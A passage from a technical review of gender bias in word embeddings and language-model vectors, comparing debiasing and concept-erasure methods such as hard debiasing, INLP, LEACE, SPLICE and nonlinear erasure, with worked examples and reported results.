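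Rakshit and colleagues say the training objective has the same two terms as before. In their printed algorithm, however, the similarity term compares the network's output with an identity matrix instead of the original similarities. If the code does the same, training pushes the vectors apart, which moves MAC towards 1 whether or not the bias is gone. Performance on a set of standard language tasks rose or fell by roughly 2 to 4%, so the new vectors retain much of the information those tasks require.

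## What remains after the gender direction is removed

Hard debiasing makes every neutral word equally close to *he* and *she*, but it changes the distances among neutral words much less. In the worked example, the neutralized vectors of *nurse* and *receptionist* have a cosine of 0.995, while those of *nurse* and *engineer* have a cosine of 0.333. The difference comes from the second coordinate, which is positive for the two words that originally leaned towards *she* and negative for the one that leaned towards *he*. This coordinate is therefore a proxy for gender, a feature that is correlated with the protected attribute but is not the attribute itself. Someone who had never seen the original vectors could still use it to sort the three words by their old gender component.

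### Indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues were aware of this problem in 2016. They used the term *indirect bias* for associations between neutral words that arise from gender. As a test case, they projected the occupation words onto the line from *football* to *softball*. The five occupations nearest the softball end were *pitcher*, *bookkeeper*, *receptionist*, *registered nurse* and *waitress*. Only *pitcher* is related to the sport. The others are probably there because both softball and these jobs are associated with women in news articles.

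To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, they write w⊥ for the vector w without its gender component and define

β(w, v) = [ w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖) ] / (w·v).

Indirect bias is the fraction of the similarity between two word vectors, w and v, that disappears when we subtract each vector's gender component and rescale the vectors to length 1. For *softball*, it is 67% with *receptionist*, 38% with *homemaker*, 35% with *waitress* and −1% with *pitcher*. For *football*, it is 42% with *maestro*, 31% with *businessman* and 2% with *footballer*.

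After hard debiasing, the occupations at the softball end of the list are *pitcher*, *infielder*, *major leaguer*, *bookkeeper* and *investigator*. Bolukbasi and colleagues find this promising but concede they have no ground truth to compare it with. *Mathematician* and *geometry*, for example, both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender.

A more basic limitation is that β counts only what lies along g. Two neutralized words have no component along g, so their β is zero however strongly other coordinates reflect gender. β can also miss proxies before debiasing. For *nurse* and *receptionist* in the worked example, β is close to zero (−0.5%), even though the second coordinate, the proxy, supplies 0.30 of their original inner product of 0.99.

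### Recovering gender from debiased vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the bias that β does not capture. They first note that most pairs of words keep nearly the same similarity after debiasing. Subtracting gender components a and b from two vectors lowers their inner product by a × b, which is only 0.0064 for two words with a typical component of 0.08. Words that were close because of a shared stereotype therefore stay close.

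They tested two embeddings. One was the hard-debiased Google News embedding, and the other was GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), whose training procedure tries to keep gender out of most of the vector from the start. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, reserve the last coordinate of each vector for gender. If w⁽ᵍ⁾ is that coordinate and w⁽ᵃ⁾ is everything else, training minimizes

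J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E.

J_G is the ordinary GloVe error. J_D gets smaller as words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition move apart in the reserved coordinate. The last term,

J_E = Σ_{w∈N} (v_g·w⁽ᵃ⁾)²,

penalizes any neutral word that has a gender component in the other coordinates. Here v_g is the average difference between male and female words in a list of pairs, and the program recalculates it at the start of each pass through the data. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can then drop the last coordinate.

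In GN-GloVe, the average projection of occupation words on the line between *he* and *she* was 0.052, compared with 0.080 in ordinary GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. However, GN-GloVe kept definitional gender better than hard debiasing did. Zhao and colleagues wrote 440 questions, each containing a definitional pair such as *waiter* and *waitress*, a stereotyped pair such as *doctor* and *nurse*, and two unrelated pairs. The definitional pair was the most parallel to *he* and *she* in 97.7% of the questions for GN-GloVe and 84.1% for hard-debiased GloVe.

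For each embedding, Gonen and Goldberg removed the gender-specific words and labelled the rest male or female by their projection on *he* − *she* in the original vectors. They then tried to recover these labels from the debiased vectors in several ways.

| | Word2vec, original | Word2vec, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
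| Correlation with male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The first row shows how well k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups by distance alone, separates the 500 most male words from the 500 most female. The algorithm doesn't use the gender labels, yet its two groups matched them far better than the 50% expected by chance. The second row shows the correlation between a word's original projection on the gender direction and the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. This correlation barely fell after debiasing. A word such as *nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

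For the last row, they trained a support vector machine on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. Its RBF kernel compares each new word with the training words by distance, which allows a curved boundary between the classes.

GN-GloVe looks better than hard debiasing in the clustering test and worse in the classifier test. K-means clustering finds the gender split only if it is among the largest differences between the words, whereas a trained classifier can use much smaller differences. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes a similar point about probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read an attribute from a language model's internal vectors. A probe's accuracy depends on the geometry of the vectors, the share of inputs that carry any evidence of the attribute and the sample size, so a low score may reflect a weak test.

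Attempts to isolate an attribute in particular coordinates have also failed in newer systems. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examined vision-language models, which place images and text in one vector space. It tested SFID, which replaces the coordinates most associated with an attribute. After SFID replaced 100 of 512 coordinates, a linear classifier could still predict gender, race and age from face images almost as well as before.

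### What projection does guarantee

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) conclude that debiasing mostly hides bias. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove that projection can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. The two results are compatible because the theorem uses a narrow definition of "unbiased".

Word2vec and GloVe implicitly factorize a matrix M. Its entry M_{w,x} measures how strongly the words w and x occur together, and each algorithm approximates it by the inner product w·x_c, where x_c is the vector that represents x as a neighbouring word. Given a list S of word pairs such as (*he*, *she*), Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to S if M_{w,x} = M_{w,y} for every pair (x, y) in S.

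Now let B be the span of the differences x − y, meaning every direction that some combination of them can produce. The theorem states that if we subtract from each word outside S its projection on B, then the matrix rebuilt from the new word vectors and the old neighbour vectors is unbiased with respect to S. The proof rests on one line:

M_{w,x} − M_{w,y} = w·(x_c − y_c) = λ w·(x − y).

The first equality is the factorization. The second uses an earlier result by the same researchers that the neighbour vectors are a constant λ times the word vectors when the factorization is exact. A projected word vector is at right angles to every difference x − y, so the right-hand side is zero and the two entries are equal.

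Standard hard debiasing does not meet the theorem's conditions. The factorization has to be exact, which isn't possible for a real corpus with 300 numbers per word. B has to be the full span, which may have ten dimensions for ten pairs, but hard debiasing subtracts only the top principal component. Equalizing then makes up for this by moving *he* and *she*, a step the theorem doesn't cover. Finally, Bolukbasi and colleagues normalized their vectors to length 1 before the projection. The theorem requires the vectors to keep their original lengths until afterward, because M can't be rebuilt from normalized vectors.

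Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs. If the difference between *policeman* and *policewoman* is not parallel to the difference between *man* and *woman*, a word debiased with *man* and *woman* may still be closer to *policeman* than to *policewoman*, or the reverse. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain Gonen and Goldberg's clusters.

A longer list would not solve the whole problem, because the theorem constrains how *nurse* relates to *he* and *she* but not how it relates to *receptionist*. A corpus in which *nurse* occurs equally often near both pronouns, and very often near *receptionist* and *caregiver*, is unbiased by this definition. In the worked example, if we project out the exact line from *he* to *she*, as the theorem requires, *nurse* has the same inner product with both original pronouns, but its cosine is still 0.99 with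 *receptionist* and 0.49 with *engineer*.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared each word's gender association in word2vec vectors with its association in the Wikipedia text used to train them. For 200 randomly chosen words, the average strength was about the same (0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors). For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, and for *nurse* it rose from 0.190 to 1.047. They attribute the increase to second-order similarity, which gives two words similar vectors when they appear near many of the same words, even if they rarely appear near each other. Second-order similarity would also explain why *nurse* stays near *receptionist* after projection.

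Other stereotypes remain, as in the 2016 analogy test, because their words are on the exempt list. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that hard debiasing with the automatically expanded version of that list preserved 80.0% of strongly gendered stereotypical analogies and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones. They replaced the list with a rule that removes a word's gender component only if that component is smaller than the word's component along a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as *doctor* and *midwife*. This rule preserved 36.7% of the stereotypical analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

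### The association test and its weaknesses

Many studies of leftover bias use the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female names. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b),

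and the effect size is

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

A positive d means that career words are closer to male names than family words are. To get a p-value, the test splits the same target words into two equal groups in every other possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large.

Gonen and Goldberg applied WEAT to both debiased embeddings. They used names instead of words such as *girl* and *brother*, which the methods already handle well. For the hard-debiased vectors, the p-values were 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and the arts, and 0.0467 for science and the arts. For GN-GloVe, they were 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064, in the same order. The value 0.000077 is 1 in 12,870, the number of ways to divide sixteen words into two groups of eight, so no other division separated the words as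 strongly as the stereotypical one. All six results are statistically significant, although the one at 0.0467 is only barely so.

Ethayarajh and colleagues raise two objections to WEAT, the first of which is that word frequency can distort its results. Cosine similarity divides the inner product of two vectors by their lengths, and in these embeddings a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose a neutral word of length 2 has an inner product of 1.2 with both *x* and *y*, but *x* has length 3 and *y* has length 2.4. Its cosines are then 0.20 and 0.25, so WEAT shows an association even though there is none under the theorem's definition. The error is usually small for pairs such as *man* and *woman*, which are about equally common in most corpora, but it could be larger for sets such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

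They also object that the choice of words can decide the result. With one word in each target set, the standard deviation is exactly half the difference between the two associations, so d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. In their tests, *door* was significantly more male than *curtain* when the attributes were *masculine* and *feminine*, but significantly more female when the attributes were *woman* and *man*. The significance means little here, because two words can be divided between the target sets in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Larger sets make the test more stable, but d still has no absolute scale, since halving every association in the embedding would leave it unchanged.

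Published results also depend on which words are used in the test. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) and *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2020) both applied hard debiasing to the same Wikipedia GloVe vectors and then tested career and family words. The effect size was 1.55 and highly significant when Wang and colleagues used first names as attributes, but 0.84 and not significant when Shin and colleagues used gendered word pairs.

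Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA), the inner product of a word's vector with the gender direction, without dividing by the vector's length. This avoids both objections. However, RIPA has the same flaw as direct bias when used to test debiased vectors, because projection sets both to zero.

In 2026, Kresin and colleagues also tracked the WEAT score as they removed gender components one by one. Direct bias nearly vanished after the first removal, but the WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again. Removing any single component on its own hardly changed the score. They infer that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions. WEAT depends heavily on its word lists, so this result alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with the clustering and classifier tests, which use no such lists.

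### Stereotype or ordinary meaning

Gonen and Goldberg label the words in their tests by their original projections on the gender direction. Recovering these labels after debiasing shows that the remaining coordinates predict the one that was removed, but not that the surviving information is a stereotype.

Some of what remains seems to be ordinary meaning. The most female words in the word2vec test were *petite*, *mums*, *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *sassy*, and the most male were *rookie*, *burly*, *hero*, *training camp* and *journeyman*. Further down, the female list included *sew*, *burqa* and *diets*, and the male list included *teammates* and *knee surgery*. Many of the male words come from sports reporting, and many of the female words concern clothing, the body or motherhood. K-means would probably separate these topics even if nobody had any stereotypes about them.

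George, Chew and Needell (2023) argue in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* that a word's stereotype can partly be estimated from its meaning, so it is unclear how far apart stereotyped words ought to be. A clustering score of 50% would mean that the clusters reveal nothing about gender, but it might also mean that *breastfeeding* is no longer near *mums*.

A useful control would be to take the 500 words at each end of an unrelated direction, such as the line from *winter* to *summer*, remove that direction and cluster the words again. If the clusters came back with 90% accuracy, the 92.5% for gender would mostly reflect the redundancy of word vectors in general. Gonen and Goldberg ran no such control. The result for occupations is less open to this criticism, because most people would want those words to be neutral. Hard debiasing also achieved its largest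 reduction in the neighbour test on occupations, from 0.747 to 0.606. Even so, *nurse* should be near other caring professions because the jobs are similar.

The criticism weakens the claim that all the remaining associations are prejudice, but it does not weaken the practical warning. Gonen and Goldberg worry mainly that a program, such as one that screens résumés, could learn to favour men from words that merely correlate with gender. It can learn this from associations that reflect ordinary meaning as easily as from stereotypes. The distinction between the two matters more to anyone trying to repair the embedding, who has to decide which associations to keep.

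### Attempts to remove the residue

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gender bias to word frequency. Common and rare words occupy different regions of an embedding, which could distort the gender direction. To test this, they duplicated every sentence containing *boy* in a corpus and retrained GloVe. The length of the difference vector between *boy* and *girl* changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*, and its angle to the other gender difference vectors also changed more.

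Double-Hard Debias subtracts one of the embedding's principal components before applying hard debiasing. It tests each candidate component by subtracting it, applying hard debiasing, and clustering the 500 most male and 500 most female words, then keeps the candidate that gives the lowest clustering accuracy. This was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec. The table gives the clustering accuracy for different numbers of words per gender.

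| | 100 words | 500 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GloVe, hard debiasing | 59.0% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| GloVe, Double-Hard Debias | 51.5% | 55.5% | 59.5% |
| Word2vec, original | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Word2vec, hard debiasing | 79.5% | 74.3% | 79.8% |
| Word2vec, Double-Hard Debias | 71.0% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

The method chose its component by minimizing the scores in the middle column, so those scores are not an independent test. For word2vec, accuracy is close to chance on the 500 words per gender used for tuning, but still 71% on the 100 most extreme. In GloVe, the effect size for career and family words hardly changed, from 1.55 after hard debiasing to 1.53 with this method.

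The method also may not remove frequency, because the selection step doesn't check whether the chosen component is related to how common words are. Wang and colleagues' printed algorithm computes the components from the whole vocabulary, but in their text they describe computing them from the 1,000 most gendered words. If they used only those words, the leading components could simply be the directions that separate the male words from the female ones.

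Clustering scores also vary considerably between teams, so they are comparable only within one study. Hard-debiased word2vec scored 74.3% in Wang and colleagues' test and 92.5% in Gonen and Goldberg's, which used the same number of words. GN-GloVe without its reserved coordinate scored 99.7% in Wang and colleagues' test, while Gonen and Goldberg reported 85.6% for GN-GloVe. One known difference is that Wang and colleagues did not normalize the vectors before hard debiasing.

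Shin and colleagues replaced the linear projection with a neural network. Their network encodes each word as 300 numbers, 295 for meaning and 5 for gender, then reconstructs the original vector from them. Training pushes the two words of a gendered pair towards the same 295 meaning numbers. It also penalizes the encoder whenever a second network can predict the gender numbers from the meaning numbers. For a neutral word such as *nurse*, the system flips the gender numbers to produce a counterfactual *nurse* of the opposite gender. The debiased vector is the midpoint between the two versions.

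In a rerun of Gonen and Goldberg's tests, one variant of this method had the lowest clustering accuracy and the weakest neighbour correlation of all the methods compared. Another variant reduced the effect size for career and family words from 1.61 to −0.09. Other methods target the neighbours directly. RAN-Debias, introduced in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020), pushes apart words that share a gender bias while trying to preserve the rest of the embedding's geometry.

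George and colleagues argue for changing the word counts before training. Suppose a corpus describes male engineers as handsome three times as often as female ones, and mentions male engineers twice as often. *Handsome* and *engineer* then occur together partly because both words tend to refer to men. If engineers were equally often men and women, the two words would occur together 6/7 as often:

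(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7.

Their method, Biased Indirect Relationship Modification (BIRM), makes this kind of correction for every pair of words that includes a neutral one. It estimates the gender of each context from the surrounding words and trains GloVe on the corrected counts. They compared it with counterfactual data substitution, which swaps gendered words such as *he* and *she* in the text with probability one half. The table gives median WEAT effect sizes over ten training runs.

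| | Original | Data substitution | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and arts, with gendered words | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
| Science and arts, with gendered words | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Professions, with stereotyped adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Maths and arts, with stereotyped adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science and arts, with stereotyped adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Data substitution randomly swaps male and female words, which in practice approximates the unbiased corpus in Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem. It reversed the sign of the direct associations in the first two rows. The indirect associations in the last three rows stayed about as strong as before, which is expected because the theorem's guarantee covers only the listed pairs.

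BIRM lowered all five, but it lowered the indirect ones only modestly, and for the last two rows the ranges over the ten runs overlap with those of the original vectors. George and colleagues also added 32,000 artificial sentences to a corpus, pairing invented adjectives and nouns with *he* or *she* to create strong stereotypes. On that corpus, BIRM reduced the median effect size between the adjectives and the nouns from 2.00 to 1.41, and individual runs ranged from 0.97 to 1.82.

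## Erasing everything a classifier could use to predict the attribute

Hard debiasing, Double-Hard Debias and BIRM all depend on lists of gendered words. Later methods start from examples labelled with the attribute, such as biographies of women and men, and remove whatever a classifier can use to predict it. Researchers call this concept erasure. They measure what remains as leakage, the accuracy of a separate classifier (the attacker) at predicting the attribute from the edited vectors. A claim of complete erasure therefore always depends on the kind of attacker used.

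Most of the experiments use BERT, an early language model that can turn a whole biography into one vector. The linear methods also suit static embeddings. If a map consists of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift, applying it to the average of a biography's word vectors gives the same result as applying it to each word vector and then averaging. Someone could therefore fit the map on labelled biographies, apply it to every word vector, and store the results as an edited embedding table.

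### Projecting out one classifier after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, is a loop. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, summarize it, and in detail it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. It gives each vector x the score w·x + b, where w is its weight vector.
2. Scale w to length 1 and subtract each vector's component along it, so that x becomes x − (x·w)w.
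3. Train a new gender classifier on the projected vectors. If it beats always guessing the larger group, return to step 2 with the new w.

Step 2 moves every vector into the nullspace, the set of vectors x for which w·x = 0. This is the same subtraction as in neutralizing, with the learned weight vector w in place of the gender direction. Later rounds can find the proxies that a single projection misses.

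The loop can also remove far more than necessary. Suppose women's vectors average (1, 0) and men's (−1, 0), and that within each group both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, but it helps a classifier cancel noise in the first, so the best weight vector is proportional to (1, −0.8). If the groups are equally large and normally distributed, this classifier is right 95% of the time. Projecting out its weights leaves only the component along (0.8, 1), where the group averages still differ, and a new classifier is right 68% of the time. A second projection leaves nothing. Deleting the first coordinate would have removed the difference in averages in one step and kept the second coordinate.

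Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, report a similar loss in practice. When they tried to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT's vectors, INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the categories better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method removed 17 dimensions.

### LEACE and its guarantee

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the loop with one formula:

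r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens the data, which means that it rescales them to have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. P projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For an attribute with two values, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·Δ)] Δ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δ,

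where Δ is the difference between the two group means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors (assuming it has an inverse). The vector w is proportional to the weights of a least-squares gender classifier. LEACE uses w to measure how much to subtract, but it subtracts along Δ, while INLP uses its classifier's weights for both.

In the example, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂), replacing the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second. This moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 1.36, compared with 2 for setting the first coordinate to zero. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear map plus a constant can equalize the group means with a smaller average squared distance.

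Equal means are the condition that matters. If zⱼ is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else, the covariance between coordinate i and zⱼ is

Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(j) × (mean of xᵢ in group j − mean of xᵢ overall).

The covariance is therefore zero for every coordinate exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

The proof that no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess takes one more step. Training minimizes a loss, such as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. This loss is a convex function of the score, so averaging the scores before computing the loss can only lower it:

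average loss in a group ≥ loss at the group's average score = loss at w·μ + b.

The average score is the same in both groups because their means are equal. A classifier that gave every example the score w·μ + b would therefore do at least as well as the one with weights w. This holds for any weights and any convex loss. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal under the logarithmic loss, the group means must be equal. The guarantee is exact for the data used to compute the means and covariances, and approximate for new data from the same source.

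### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Four clusters of equal size show the limits of this result. Women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But x₁x₂ is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so the hyperbola x₁x₂ = ½ separates the groups perfectly. An attacker that can multiply coordinates, or a neural network that can approximate multiplication, recovers gender every time.

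The linear rule "woman if x₁ + x₂ > 1" is still right for three of the four clusters here, or 75% of people, while a constant guess is right for 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns average loss, where confident mistakes are penalized heavily, and sets no limit on accuracy.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked what happens when someone trains a classifier for an ordinary task on the erased vectors. They call vectors log-linearly guarded if no log-linear model (linear scores turned into probabilities by a softmax) can predict the attribute from them better than a guess made without the vectors. Earlier researchers had assumed that a linear task classifier trained on such vectors could not use the attribute either.

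They prove a version of this for tasks with two labels. A linear classifier for such a task divides the space with a flat boundary, and anyone who guesses gender from its output is using that same boundary. If no flat boundary predicts gender, the classifier's label can't predict it either. The proof applies to simplified models that output only two probabilities, one for each side of the boundary, and it requires the vectors to be guarded against all such models.

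A second result limits how much the task classifier's outputs can differ between women and men. Suppose the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts gender with an accuracy more than ε above 50%. For each of the task classifier's two labels, take the absolute difference between the share of women and the share of men who receive it. The two differences add up to at most 4ε. In the four-cluster example, ε is 0.25, and a task classifier with the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1 gives one label to half the women and none of the men. The differences then total 1, which is exactly the limit. Equal group means don't guarantee a small ε, so they don't guarantee that women and men receive the labels at similar rates.

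With more labels, the protection can fail completely. A four-label classifier with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), in that order, gives each quadrant its own label, so the first and third labels are assigned only to women and the other two only to men. Each of the four scores has the same average for women as for men, but picking the highest score is not a linear operation, and this step reveals gender.

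Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios after erasing gender from BERT's vectors with RLACE, a linear method that trains a projection against a gender classifier. For 15 random pairs of occupations, classifiers trained to tell the two occupations apart leaked little about gender. Two-label classifiers built to leak gender leaked somewhat more, because the erasure did not carry over perfectly to new biographies. With four to eight labels, classifiers built to leak gender recovered almost all the gender information. Those labels were arbitrary codes, not occupations, so the experiment shows that the leak is possible but not how much an ordinary 28-occupation classifier leaks.

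### Frozen and retrained final layers

Belrose and colleagues also measured how LEACE affects occupation predictions on Bias in Bios. They summarized the TPR gaps across the 28 occupations by their root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

| | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, refitted classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

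The middle row's description is ambiguous, but the contrast with refitting implies that this classifier kept the weights it learned from the original vectors. With those weights frozen, erasure more than halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

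A theorem by Holsteg and colleagues suggests that a better linear projection would not have avoided the rebound. Many projections remove the same directions and differ only in where they put the remaining information. If someone retrains a linear final layer without regularization (a penalty on large weights), and the training loss has a unique minimum, all these projections lead to the same predictions. In the earlier example, LEACE gives (0.8x₂, x₂) and deleting the first coordinate gives (0, x₂). Both contain only x₂, and a retrained layer can give it any weight. A frozen layer with weights (1, 0) would output 0.8x₂ for the first and zero for the second. The choice of projection therefore matters when the layer is frozen or when the retraining penalizes large weights.

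They designed SPLICE for these two cases. LEACE requires a matrix P that removes the covariance between the vectors and gender. SPLICE adds the requirement that P leave the covariance with the task label unchanged:

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

Here Σ_xz holds the vectors' covariances with gender, and Σ_xy holds their covariances with the task label. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that moves the vectors least. No matrix meets both conditions if, in some direction, the task label and gender covary with the vectors in the same way.

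In a test on Bias in Bios, researchers trained classifiers to distinguish professors from other people. They made training sets in which being a professor was increasingly correlated with being male, erased gender, and retrained the last layer with a penalty. As the correlation grew, SPLICE kept higher accuracy than LEACE, overall and in the worst of the four combinations of gender and occupation. The researchers did not report TPR gaps for this test, and SPLICE's guarantee covers only linear attackers.

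In the frozen case, they edited the last layer of Llama language models and measured whether the next word after a prompt about a profession was *he* or *she*. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for *plumber*) and a factual score (high for *waiter*, low for *waitress*). The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of *he*, so 1 means no effect.

| | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
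|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the effect of stereotypes and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE. But even though SPLICE preserves a covariance exactly, the factual effect was larger than the original in one model and smaller in the other.

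Freezing the layer can also reduce accuracy. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applied LEACE inside a trained classifier for two occupations with very skewed gender shares. Accuracy fell from 96.7% to 60.5%, and fairness hardly changed.

### Erasure without attribute labels

All these methods need to know each person's gender, which many organizations don't record or may not use. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use people's descriptions of themselves instead. Their data come from four Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, where the task is to predict whether readers found an answer helpful. They turn each answer (with its question) into a vector x and its author's profile text into a vector h, and compute

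Ω = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢhᵢᵀ.

The singular value decomposition of Ω gives the directions in which answers vary most closely with profiles. The method, H-SAL, removes the top 50 directions. It extends an earlier method, SAL, which uses attribute labels in place of h.

Shao and colleagues compared SAL and H-SAL for five attributes on each of the four sites, averaging over three language models. H-SAL narrowed the group gap in 19 of the 20 cases and left a smaller gap than SAL in 13. For country on Stack Overflow, H-SAL reduced the gap from 11.5 to 2.0 percentage points, while SAL reduced it to 3.4. Accuracy fell in all 20 cases, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The comparison is uneven because SAL removes only a few directions, but removing 50 random directions changed the gaps much less than H-SAL did in most cases.

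The results for gender, which the researchers inferred from display names, are much weaker. The gap fell from 2.8 to 1.4 points on the mathematics site and from 11.6 to 10.4 on Super User, but rose from 0.3 to 1.5 on Stack Overflow. After erasure, accuracy on these gender-balanced data was only 52 to 58%, when guessing would give 50%, so the classifiers had little predictive skill even where the gap shrank. The main results don't include an attempt to recover the attributes from the erased vectors, so the smaller gaps don't show that the attributes are gone.

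### Matching whole distributions

To stop an attacker that can draw curved boundaries, the two groups must match in more than their means. LEOPARD, a method from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, searches for a projection after which the groups have the same distribution. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) among women + average k(x, x′) among men − 2 × average k(x, x′) between a woman and a man.

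The function k is close to 1 for vectors that are near each other and close to 0 for distant ones. With a suitable k, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the four-cluster example, projecting every vector onto the horizontal axis makes the groups' distributions identical, because half of each group lands at 1 and half at −1, but it also removes one of the two dimensions.

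Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD by training neural networks to predict gender from the vectors it produced. On GloVe vectors of male-leaning and female-leaning words, the networks' accuracy fell from 100% to 51.8%, where chance is 50%. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier, tested on different words, still reached 88.88% after hard debiasing. LEOPARD kept only 125 dimensions of the GloVe vectors, and the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. On Bias in Bios with BERT, keeping 150 dimensions lowered accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, while always guessing the majority gender would score 53.5%. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

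A much smaller loss of accuracy is possible if the map can bend. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train two neural networks together. An encoder turns the vector x into a code z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the person's gender c. Training minimizes

average ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c),

where HSIC is a measure of dependence that, like the MMD, is zero only when z and c are independent. Because the decoder receives gender separately, z has no need to carry it. The reconstruction term rewards z for keeping everything else. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of gender, then z provably contains as much information about x as any gender-independent code can.

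On Bias in Bios with BERT, an attacker with five hidden layers recovered gender about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the majority gender. Occupation accuracy was about 74%, down from 80.5% with the original vectors. At the same leakage, the previous best method, Obliviator, reached about 61% occupation accuracy, even when it used occupation labels during erasure. Three other kinds of attacker recovered gender from the new codes between 54.3% and 56.8% of the time. The results are strong, although Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for each method. With vectors from a Llama model, occupation accuracy was about 81%, but the attacker recovered gender about 63% of the time.

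The codes are not fully independent of the erased attribute, either. In similar experiments on tweets, where the attribute was race as indicated by dialect, a statistical test detected no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 10 of 20 samples on one task and 13 of 20 on the other.

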